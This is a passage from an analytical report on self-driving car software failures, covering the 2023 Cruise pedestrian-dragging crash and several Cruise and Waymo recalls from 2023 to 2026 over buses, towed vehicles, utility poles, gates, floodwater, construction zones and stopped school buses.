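| −0.25 | 19.1 | – | Commands braking and a steer to the right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her | Detects a collision and places it at the side |
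| 0.23 | – | Left front wheel runs over her | Anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | 0 | Car stops | – |
| 1.83 | Rises to 7.7 at most | Car moves off, dragging her | Starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | – | Left front wheel spins | Traction control activates |
| 5.8 | – | – | Detects a wheel-speed mismatch; begins to stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop | – |

### The first collision

The software detected the woman 38 seconds before impact, classified her correctly and tracked her until just after the Nissan hit her. She was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A learned model predicted that she would be out of the car's lane before the car arrived, and she was. The planner relied on this prediction, and the car accelerated towards her for the 2.6 seconds she was in front of it. Koopman considers this a possible breach of California law, which requires a driver approaching someone on a crosswalk to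 reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to protect them. The wording is open to dispute, but a slower car would have had more time to react to what happened next.

By 4.8 seconds before impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The planner compared each path with the car's own and found no conflict. It did not check whether the two might hit each other, so it could not predict that one would knock the other into the car's lane. Cruise staff later called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, counters that a vehicle throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable.

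Exponent's own figures suggest that the car could have avoided the woman by reacting to the Nissan's collision with her, though Exponent concluded that it might have been unable to. Exponent calculated that the car would have stopped short of her if it had been commanded to brake when she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan had hit her two seconds before that, when the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it would hit her. It needed only about 7 metres to stop at the average deceleration it later achieved. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

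By the time the car braked, its software could no longer reliably classify the pedestrian and had detected only "occupied space" ahead. Cruise had written a cautious rule that the car should treat an unidentified object in its path as a possible pedestrian and brake hard. The rule triggered braking, but the command came about half a second after she landed and reduced the car's speed at impact by only 0.5 mph.

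### Why the software recorded a side impact

A separate part of Cruise's software, the collision detection subsystem, registers an impact, estimates its severity and selects the car's response. It uses the tracked positions of objects just before contact to decide whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right.

Those positions came largely from lidar. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its body hid most of her from the sensors. Only one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane, remained in view. The software therefore estimated that she was beside the car instead of in front of it, and the subsystem recorded a side impact.

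The subsystem misjudged where the pedestrian was. The loss of the "pedestrian" label did not cause this error, because when the subsystem selects a response, it only distinguishes motor vehicles and other large objects from everything else, which it treats as a person. Exponent therefore ruled out the unstable classification as a cause of the second movement.

The subsystem placed the impact at the car's side, but other evidence could have corrected it. The car had braked for occupied space in front of it a quarter of a second earlier. A camera on the car's left also showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained the software on images of legs sticking out from under a car.

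### The pull-over rule

The subsystem's response is a coded rule. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives its purpose as minimising safety risks "and other disruption" after a collision. In many cases the car pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stops where it is. The choice depends on who or what else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this crash, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The supposed side impact led to a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", which required the car to be in the lane nearest the kerb.

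Pulling over is meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stopped state intended to reduce danger when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving. Koopman points out that the standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that makes the risk as low as possible. Cruise's procedures for the most serious system failures had the car stop in its lane. The definition is also about the risk of future crashes, which makes it a poor guide when the car has just hit someone.

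After a minor side impact, pulling over is sensible. Suppose a van scrapes the robotaxi's door at 10 mph, leaving both vehicles working and nobody on the ground. If the robotaxi stays in a busy lane, it may be hit from behind or hold up an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had already made dozens of complaints about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting emergency scenes. Smart Cities Dive reports that complaints about stranded Cruise cars began almost as soon as the service did, in summer 2022. Koopman conjectures that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to such criticism.

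Moving a car with someone under it is far more dangerous than blocking the lane, but the rule had no condition that checked whether a person was under the car.

A second error helped set the car in motion. The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a cycle lane to its right, so it met the rule's requirement for where to stop. But Cruise's stored map had the outer edge of that lane mislabelled, and the software calculated that the car still had to move. It could have travelled up to 100 feet while searching for a place to stop. It stopped after 20 feet because the woman's body was resisting its motion. This made one rear wheel turn by a different amount from the others, which the car's fault monitoring treated as a malfunction. The car then took three seconds to stop because, as Koopman notes, the prescribed response to this type of fault was to slow down gradually.

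### Was the fault in perception, in the rule or in the link between them?

Exponent identifies the car's false finding of a side impact as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Both were wrong inputs to the rule, and correcting either would probably have kept the car still. Exponent attributes the fault to the car's estimate of its surroundings and leaves the rule largely unexamined.

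The crash was also partly a case of wrong intent, because the rule itself was at fault. Since the subsystem treats anything other than a large object as a person, it had in effect recorded a side impact with a person, and its prescribed response was still to drive on. Someone struck by the side of a car can fall under its rear wheels, so even an accurate report of a side impact would not have shown that it was safe to move. Koopman likewise calls it a problematic strategy to move the car after any impact that might involve a pedestrian. The tables Cruise blacked out may contain further conditions, such as a limit on impact speed, but any such conditions did not stop the car from pulling over after a collision at 18.6 mph.

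The perception system also gave the rule a single answer, "side", apparently without any indication of how poor the evidence was. Yet the software had been losing and regaining track of the woman for most of the previous two seconds. If Cruise had programmed the car to stay put when tracking was unstable, the same sensors and detector would have been enough to prevent the dragging.

The rule also did not take account of what had just happened. The car had tracked a pedestrian for 36 seconds, lost track of her a few metres away and then hit something. A human driver would have connected these events. Exponent accepts that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

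### Requiring more certainty before moving than before stopping

Designers can set a stricter standard for moving off than for braking. The 1/(k + 1) threshold from the first section is a rough guide to how much stricter it should be.

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless emergency stop, k is 1,000, and a moving car should brake when the probability that someone is in its path exceeds about 0.1%. Waiting needlessly does less harm when the car has already stopped. It jolts no passengers, and on a street with a 25 mph limit, a stopped car is probably less likely to be hit from behind than one that brakes without warning. If a needless wait does a tenth as much harm as a needless emergency stop, k rises to 10,000, and the car should move only if the probability that someone is underneath it is below about 0.01%. These figures are invented, but software probably couldn't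 justify so low an estimate just after the car hit something that was not a vehicle.

Waiting also gives the car time to gather information. A car that stays stopped gets no closer to anyone, unlike Uber's car, whose action suppression delayed braking as it approached a pedestrian. The Cruise car sent a request to the company's remote assistance centre in Arizona, where staff could advise it, but did not wait for an answer. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to notes from an internal Cruise review, one of them saw the woman "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, though Quinn Emanuel could not interview the two operators quoted in the notes. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from the remote centre before moving again.

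Under this requirement, the car would block a lane for perhaps another minute if the remote staff responded promptly. If the connection failed, the car would have to wait for someone to reach it. Cruise's support workers arrived at this crash within 10 to 15 minutes.

The number of stranded cars would depend on what triggers the rule. Collisions that injure pedestrians are rare, and this was Cruise's first in more than five million miles. But a rule that covered every impact with something other than a vehicle would also keep a car in place after it clipped a traffic cone or a passer-by kicked it. Cruise's recall filing gives no figures for how often such things happened. Remote staff could quickly release most of these cars after checking the video, and a car that had hit nothing could still pull over as before, so the rule would probably add little to the obstruction already caused by cars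 stopping for other reasons. A motorway would be a harder case, because a stationary car there is in much more danger from the traffic behind it.

Cruise could also have reduced its dependence on remote staff by programming the car to stay still after a collision until it had accounted for everyone it had recently tracked nearby. Koopman recommends something like this for pedestrians who drop out of tracking. The car would sometimes wait just because a bystander had walked behind a bus, but only after a collision, when a short wait is easy to justify.

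### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the collision detection subsystem in all 950 of its driverless systems. It told the federal road-safety regulator that, with its new software update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. Cruise had already installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning those cars to the road.

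The filing does not explain how the update works. Cruise may have improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, extended the list of collisions after which the car stays put, or done both. A better estimate alone would still let the car drive on after its side had struck someone. The recall covered only what the car does after a collision, not the planner's failure to consider collisions between other road users or the half-second delay in braking.

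The day after the crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called it an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided not to ground the fleet. Cruise later estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, such a collision would be rare in the roughly five million miles Cruise had driven, but a fleet that drove 200 million miles, the distance Waymo claims, would have between 2 and 20.

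Cruise did not point out the dragging when it first briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the car's behaviour and this omission. Cruise halted its driverless fleet nationwide two days later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

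## Recalls over unusual objects and road conditions, 2023 to 2026

Six months before the dragging, Cruise had recalled its software over a much milder collision, and Waymo has filed several recalls since. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its driving software must write and send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a recall report that describes the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy. Robotaxi companies own their fleets, so the remedy is usually an update or restriction that they apply without taking any car to a dealer.

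These reports provide much less evidence than the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash. Each is about four pages long and contains no sensor logs. In all six reports discussed here, the company left the field for the defect's cause empty or entered "NR", for "not reported". The causes given below therefore come from the companies' descriptions of the defects and, in two cases, from their blog posts. Each vehicle count covers every driverless car with the affected software, so a recall of 444 vehicles does not mean that 444 cars malfunctioned.

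### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph, causing minor damage and no injuries. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. It had pulled out of a bus stop in front of the car and then slowed down. Cruise's blog post *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* describes the bus's behaviour as reasonable and predictable.

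The car's sensors at first detected both sections of the bus, and its software identified the bus as one that could bend. The software therefore predicted that the rear section would follow the front section's path. As the bus moved into the lane, the rear section completely hid the front one, but the software kept predicting that the front section would move forward with the traffic and that the rear section would keep moving too. The car braked too late, although its sensors could detect the rear section slowing down.

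Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes the defect as inaccurate prediction of articulated vehicles. The error could occur only when the car first detected both sections of the other vehicle, the rear section then hid the front one, and the vehicle slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. The recall covered 300 driving systems, and Cruise installed new software on all of them on 25 March, two days after the collision.

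The rule that a car should brake behind a slowing vehicle was sound, but its input, a prediction that the bus would keep moving, was wrong. Cruise's software relied for too long on earlier observations. Uber's software had made almost the opposite mistake in Tempe, where it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever her label changed. In both cases, the software gave more weight to an assumption about how such an object should move than to the measurement of how it was moving. A simpler program that treated the back of the bus as an ordinary vehicle might well have braked in time.

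The car may have braked only slightly too late. Cruise gave neither its initial speed nor its distance from the bus, so the figures in this example are invented. A car travelling at 20 mph and braking at 6 m/s² needs about 6.7 metres to stop. If it starts braking 5 metres from a stationary bus, about a fifth of a second too late, it hits the bus at 10 mph.

Cruise argued that the problem was exceptionally rare. Its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind, and its simulations suggested that such a collision was very unlikely even in similar conditions. But Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January, ten weeks before the collision, so the miles its cars drove before then don't show how often the fault would cause a crash.

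Waymo had a similar problem on 11 December 2023, when two of its cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the traffic lane on the right, where a Waymo car came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup. Neither Waymo car had a passenger, and both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

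Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the pickup's position to a significant steering angle on its rearmost axle. A pickup towed backwards has its steerable wheels at the rear, so it rolls at an angle if those wheels are turned. Waymo said the defect was that its software could incorrectly predict how a vehicle towed this way would move. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo installed new software on them between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

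Waymo did not disclose what its software had predicted. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), a blog post, cites a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks as the cause. The word "persistent" suggests that the software predicted the pickup would soon line up behind the tow truck, as a trailer does after swinging wide in a turn. If so, the prediction was the same kind of wrong input as in the Cruise collision, because the software again relied on how connected vehicles normally move.

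Waymo described such an encounter as exceptionally rare, which is plausible. But all the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so they can all make the same mistake, while human drivers' mistakes vary more. In this case, one badly towed pickup led to two collisions within minutes.

The recall was also less voluntary than the blog post's title suggests. Waymo filed its report after five discussions with NHTSA and wrote in it that the collisions warranted a report "to fulfill relevant notification obligations".

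### The utility pole and its damage score

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. The collision damaged the car but injured nobody. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a car could hit a pole or a similar permanent object if four conditions held at once:

1. The object was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
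2. The perception system gave the object a low damage score.
3. The object was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over near it.
4. There was no other object near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

Waymo does not define "damage score" in the report and has not published how it calculates or uses these scores. The score is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would cause. A self-driving car needs some such estimate because braking hard or swerving for every plastic bag would be dangerous.

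An invented example shows how a low damage score could lead to the crash, using the kind of planner formula described in the first section. Suppose damage scores run from 0 to 100, and a path certain to hit an object gets a penalty equal to the object's score. Steering away gets a penalty of 5, because it requires a sharper turn and leaves the car in a worse place to stop. The planner chooses the path with the lower penalty, so it would hit an object that scores below 5.

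| Object in the car's path | Damage score | Cost of driving on | Cost of steering away | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 1 | 1 | 5 | Drive over it |
| Utility pole, realistic score | 80 | 80 | 5 | Steer away |
| Utility pole, low score | 2 | 2 | 5 | Hit the pole |
| Same pole with a large bin beside it | 2 and 20 | 22 | 5 | Steer away from both |
| Same pole behind a hard edge on the map | 2 | Not allowed | 5 | Steer away |

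With a score of 2, hitting the pole appears to carry a smaller penalty than steering away from it. The last two rows show why Waymo's other conditions mattered. A bin next to the pole would have made the car avoid both, and a hard edge on the map would have ruled out the path regardless of the pole's score. If the car had been driving down the middle of the alley, the pole would not have been in its path.

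The kind of failure depends on where the score came from. If the perception system estimated it incorrectly from sensor data, the planner received a wrong input. If someone at Waymo had assigned a low score to utility poles as a class, the car behaved as designed, and the failure would be closer to wrong intent. Waymo's statement that the perception system "assigned" the score is compatible with both explanations.

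Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, asked how a low damage score for utility poles could have got through peer reviews, simulation and road testing until a crash revealed it. Waymo does not appear to have answered him publicly. Its four conditions may explain why the problem did not show up in road testing. Most utility poles stand beyond a kerb, where the map would normally show a hard edge, so the car would have avoided them even with a wrong score. But that does not explain why reviewers missed the error, which they would have seen in a list of the software's scores for common objects, without any driving.

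Koopman and Waymo also seem to disagree about the map. Koopman argues that it contained no error, since the whole surface of the alley was drivable except for the poles. But the map was incomplete by Waymo's own specifications, which call for a hard edge between such poles and the drivable surface, and Waymo wrote that it was updating its maps to meet them.

The recall covered 672 vehicles. By 6 June, Waymo had given all of them a software update to improve their response to poles and a map update that added the missing edges. The software update was the more important change because the map edits protect cars only around poles that Waymo has mapped. Waymo did not say whether the software update corrected the scores or changed how the planner used them.

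### Gates, chains and similar barriers

The utility pole recall followed a single collision, but Waymo's cars hit gates and chains repeatedly over about two years. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven such collisions that happened between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then told the agency about nine more, the last of them on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury.

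Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection". In this report's terms, some collisions could have come from wrong inputs and others from weak responses, but Waymo did not say how many came from each. A thin chain across a driveway probably reflects few laser pulses, so the software might miss it or treat it as noise. A gate is much easier to detect, but the software also has to determine whether it is shut. Waymo did not report damage scores for these collisions, so it is unclear whether the fault was related to the one behind the pole collision.

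The recall covered 1,212 vehicles. Waymo says it was already working on the problem when NHTSA began its investigation. On 7 November 2024 it released the software that became the remedy, and by 26 December it had installed it throughout the fleet. The last reported collision therefore happened during the rollout, and Waymo did not say whether the car involved had the new version. It claimed only that the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, and gave no figures.

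Waymo did not file the recall report until May 2025, more than four months after it had finished updating the cars and almost two and a half years after the first collision on NHTSA's list.

### Flood water

The next two recalls concern whether a road was safe or legal to drive on. Waymo filed both in 2026, some months after its December 2025 recall over stopped school buses.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into Salado Creek, and that flooding had stranded another empty Waymo car in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

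Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that one of its cars "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo described the defect as a tendency on higher-speed roads to slow down but not stop for a lane that might be too flooded to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Slowing down is sensible in shallow water and gives the car more time to examine the road, but it doesn't make deep water safe to enter. The car should have stopped before the water unless it could confirm that the way was clear.

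Waymo didn't explain why the problem was limited to faster roads. One possible reason is that a needless stop is more dangerous there, because the car may be hit from behind. The 1/(k + 1) threshold from the first section shows roughly how much this should matter. Suppose that driving into deep water is 500 times as harmful as a needless stop on a quiet street. The car should then stop there if the probability that the water is too deep exceeds about 0.2%. If a needless stop is five times as harmful on a faster road, the threshold rises to about 1%. On these invented figures, the car should still stop on the faster road for water with even a small chance of being impassable.

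Judging the depth of floodwater is harder than detecting it. A flood can look much the same whether it is ten centimetres deep or a metre. A car could in principle estimate the depth by comparing the height of the water's surface with the height of the road on a stored map, but this would not show how fast the water was flowing or whether the road had washed away. Waymo has not said whether its cars do this.

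On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict its cars at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. It described these restrictions as an interim remedy while it developed a final one. Ferrell (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*, quotes the company as saying it was working on "additional software safeguards". NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated 11 May, marks the remedy as not supplied and requires an amended report that describes it.

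No such report appears to be public, and Waymo does not seem to have announced a final remedy by late November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* (2026) states that the company issued a software update for the problem, but this may refer to the interim restrictions. Waymo's recall report lists no software update.

RecentlyHeard's *Atlanta Waymos Stuck In Road Flooding Prompt Pause In Operations* describes similar events in Atlanta shortly after the recall, when flood water stranded several driverless cars. One was carrying a journalist from the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* and got stuck more than once. Waymo paused its service in Atlanta and four Texas cities that month.

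On 18 November a storm brought downtown San Francisco almost as much rain in a day as it usually gets in all of November. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before suspending service shortly after 11 a.m. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, nevertheless counted at least five Waymo cars stuck in flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and staff moved it remotely to the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts.

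It is unclear whether the San Francisco cars repeated the fault that led to Waymo's recall. If they stopped because they had detected water, they avoided the San Antonio car's error, but stopped too late to keep junctions clear. If they drove into water that disabled them, the fault had recurred on slower city streets, which the recall did not cover. Infobae describes one car as disabled, whereas Engadget wrote that the cars seemed "unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. The car that staff eventually moved had clearly not broken down.

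### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in two ways in the spring of 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off an adjacent lane and entered lanes where construction was under way.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that a car might drive through such a zone at speed because the car was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

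The Phoenix events involved wrong inputs, because Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. The Bay Area events may have involved wrong inputs, a rule conflict or both. The defect also covers driving through a zone at speed, and the remedy includes slowing down when the car detects that it may be in one. This suggests that the earlier software slowed the car too little or not at all, which would be a weak response or a missing case.

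Waymo does not identify the "other freeway hazards" or explain how its software ranks them. A hypothetical example shows how the priorities could have gone wrong. Suppose a lorry ahead brakes sharply, and the planner estimates a 2% chance of hitting it if the car stays in its lane. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000, staying in the lane has an expected penalty of 20. Crossing the cones has a penalty of 10, with no calculated collision risk because the lane behind them is empty. The car therefore drives into the construction zone.

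If engineers raise the penalty for crossing the cones to 50, the car stays in its lane and brakes. If the lorry slides towards the car and the probability of a collision reaches 50%, the penalty for staying in the lane rises to 500, and the car still crosses the cones to escape, as it probably should. If the designers ranked "never enter a construction zone" above avoiding any other hazard, as in a strict version of Censi and colleagues' rulebooks, the car would stay in its lane and might be hit. The priority given to avoiding construction zones therefore has to outweigh small risks but not large ones. It also has to account for workers the car may not yet have seen in a lane that looks empty.

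These priorities help only if the car recognises the closure, because otherwise crossing the cones carries no extra penalty. Waymo's "and/or" wording does not specify how many of the seven cars failed to recognise it.

Elliot Slade, a passenger whose robotaxi drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance and that the car "sped up". *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that police chased the car before it left the highway. Slade's account matches Waymo's description of cars driving through such zones at speed, but as a passenger he could not have known whether the software had recognised the zone.

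After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. These measures did not prevent the Bay Area events in May, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In June it began installing software that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and reduced the car's speed inside them. It also added measures to keep cars out of planned construction zones and let remote assistance do more if a car entered one. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

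*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down.

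California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all its US markets. It told reporters that the Route 101 events had involved no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with 13 cars entering construction zones in the spring and three more in November, after a recall meant to fix the problem.

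The traffic break may also have exposed a gap in the June update. According to Waymo's report, the new software responded better to emergency vehicles "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". Police can run a traffic break anywhere on a freeway, and a car that detected no sign of construction might not have benefited from the update.

### Software updates, map edits and limits on driving

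| Recall | Kind of failure | Remedy | Time from first event to full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus | Wrong input | Software | 2 days |
| Towed pickup | Wrong input | Software | 32 days |
| Utility pole | Wrong input or wrong intent | Software and map edits | 16 days |
| Gates and chains | Wrong input or weak response | Software | About 2 years |
| Flood water | Weak response | Limits on driving and map edits, both interim | No final remedy announced after 7 months |
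| Construction zones | Wrong input, rule conflict and perhaps weak response or missing case | Limits on driving, then software and operational changes | 79 days |

Five of the six remedies included new software, but neither company said whether it had retrained a neural network or rewritten code. The difference matters because engineers can check rewritten code by reading it but have to test a retrained network, including on situations it used to handle well.

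The evidence that the software updates worked comes mostly from the companies. Cruise relied on its own simulations, and Waymo's reports included no test results. The lack of further recalls over towed pickups is also weak evidence. Waymo had encountered one such pickup in about 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. At that rate, it would have encountered roughly 19 more in the 190 million miles since, enough for a fair test of the update, but a rate based on a single encounter could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Closed freeway lanes are far more common, and the limits of the June update became clear there within about four months of the cars' return.

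Map edits give the car information that it would otherwise have to estimate from its sensors. A hard edge mapped in front of a utility pole protects the car even if perception misjudges the pole. Map edits are a strong safeguard for permanent objects, and a company can make similar edits for roadworks if it learns about them in time. They can't protect a car from a towed pickup or a chain that someone put up an hour ago.

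Restricting where and when the cars drive narrows their operational design domain. Waymo could do this on the day of the San Antonio incident, without knowing how to fix the software. The restriction also addressed several possible faults, because a car that isn't on a flooded road can't misjudge the water or respond to it badly.

But a restriction works only if someone predicts the danger. Waymo can reliably keep its cars off freeways because their locations are fixed, but flooding is harder to predict because it depends on rain, drainage and the shape of each street. The San Francisco storm stranded cars even though Waymo had been watching the forecast. When more storms approached the following week, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the expected flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).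 An earlier pause is safer, but it leaves passengers without service on days when most streets may stay dry.

Freeway restrictions also have drawbacks. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* (2026) reports that they could change the routes, length and price of trips in California. The restrictions prevent the driverless fleet from gathering evidence about how new software performs on freeways, so Waymo has continued testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will consider lifting its ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

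## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026: a changed prediction method and a rule about not blocking traffic

Six months before the construction-zone recall, Waymo recalled its software over another misplaced priority and described the mechanism in more detail.

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side while children get on or off. On an undivided road, traffic in both directions must generally stop and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and folds the arm away. By January 2026, school districts in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, had recorded more than 30 cases of Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses, according to Education Week (2026).

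### How a car that had stopped came to drive on

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

1. The car stops or slows down for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While the car is yielding, the software estimates what the bus and other vehicles nearby intend to do.
3. From this estimate, the software determines that the car may be impeding a "priority vehicle", a group that includes public buses and school buses.
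4. A feature meant to keep priority vehicles moving makes the car proceed, so that it is no longer in the way.
5. The car passes the bus while the lights are still flashing or the arm is still out.

Waymo sensibly intended its robotaxis to move when they are blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out, and to stay where they are when a school bus is loading children. These behaviours conflict only when the software estimates that a loading school bus is trying to leave. A stationary bus with a car close by could be waiting for passengers or for the car to move, and a school bus's red lights and stop arm are meant to show that it is waiting for passengers. In these encounters, Waymo's software gave more weight to its estimate that the bus was trying to leave than to those signals.

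This was a rule conflict, usually set off by a wrong input, though in some cases the input may have been right. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the notice that opened the agency's first investigation, describes an event in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. A car stopped at the mouth of that street could have been in the bus's way, but it still had to wait.

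Waymo addressed the conflict by changing its software so that keeping out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This is a more reliable fix than a better estimate of intentions would have been, because it works even when the estimate is wrong. It still depends on the car recognising that the signals are active.

### Why neither part caused the behaviour alone

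Waymo's software had the feature for priority vehicles before August 2025, but the feature did not produce this behaviour then. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The table shows how the feature and the new prediction method combined, on the assumption that Waymo kept the new method when it fixed the fault.

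| Software | Prediction method | Higher priority at a stopped school bus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August | Old | Not impeding the bus | Stays, because the software does not find that it is in the way |
| August release | New | Not impeding the bus | Drives on |
| November remedy | New | Remaining stationary | Stays, even if the software finds that it is in the way |

The priorities were therefore already wrong before August, but the mistake hadn't shown under the old prediction method. Suppose the car moves off whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle. If the estimate beside a loading school bus is 20% with the old method and 60% with the new one, the car now moves off where it used to wait, although nobody has changed the feature that moves it. These figures are invented, as Waymo has published none.

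Testing either component by itself could easily have missed the problem. Engineers usually judge a prediction method by comparing its output with what other vehicles went on to do. Suppose the old method is wrong in 50 out of 1,000 encounters with buses and the new one in only 30. The new method is better by that measure. But if 10 of its 30 errors involve loading school buses, and none of the old method's errors do, the more accurate software will illegally pass 10 school buses. The priority feature would also pass its own test because, as its designers intended, it moves the car when its input indicates that the car is blocking a bus.

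To find the fault before release, engineers would have had to run the complete software on scenes with stopped school buses and check whether the car stayed put until the bus driver withdrew the signals. They would also have had to repeat this after a prediction change that seemed unrelated to school buses, because a new prediction method alters the input to every planner feature that uses predicted intentions. The constant re-tuning of planner costs that Sadat and colleagues complained of came from a milder form of the same dependence. Waymo does not state in its recall report which tests the August release passed, so it is unclear whether it tested such scenes and missed the fault or never tested them.

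Waymo also does not say whether the changed prediction method was a learned component. It probably involved one, because in the design Waymo described publicly in 2025, a neural network predicts what other road users will do. But the change could have been a retrained network, a different kind of network or new code for interpreting a network's output. The feature for priority vehicles could also be coded or learned. The conflict would work the same way in each case, though engineers would find it easier to correct a priority they had coded.

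### From the first event to the recall

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo links to the fault: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds |
| 25 September | First linked citation |
| October | Waymo's engineers study a rise in school-bus passes and identify the cause |
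| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
| 14 November | Last of 12 linked citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

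Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring and had fixed the whole fleet 56 days later. In its report, Waymo mentions no restriction on driving in the meantime. Waymo could perhaps have kept its cars away from school bus routes at certain hours or gone back to the older prediction method, but it does not say whether it considered either. After the San Antonio flood the following April, it restricted its cars on the same day.

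The first event on Waymo's list has the same date as the Atlanta event that led to NHTSA's investigation. They may be different events, because Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and NHTSA describes one that stopped.

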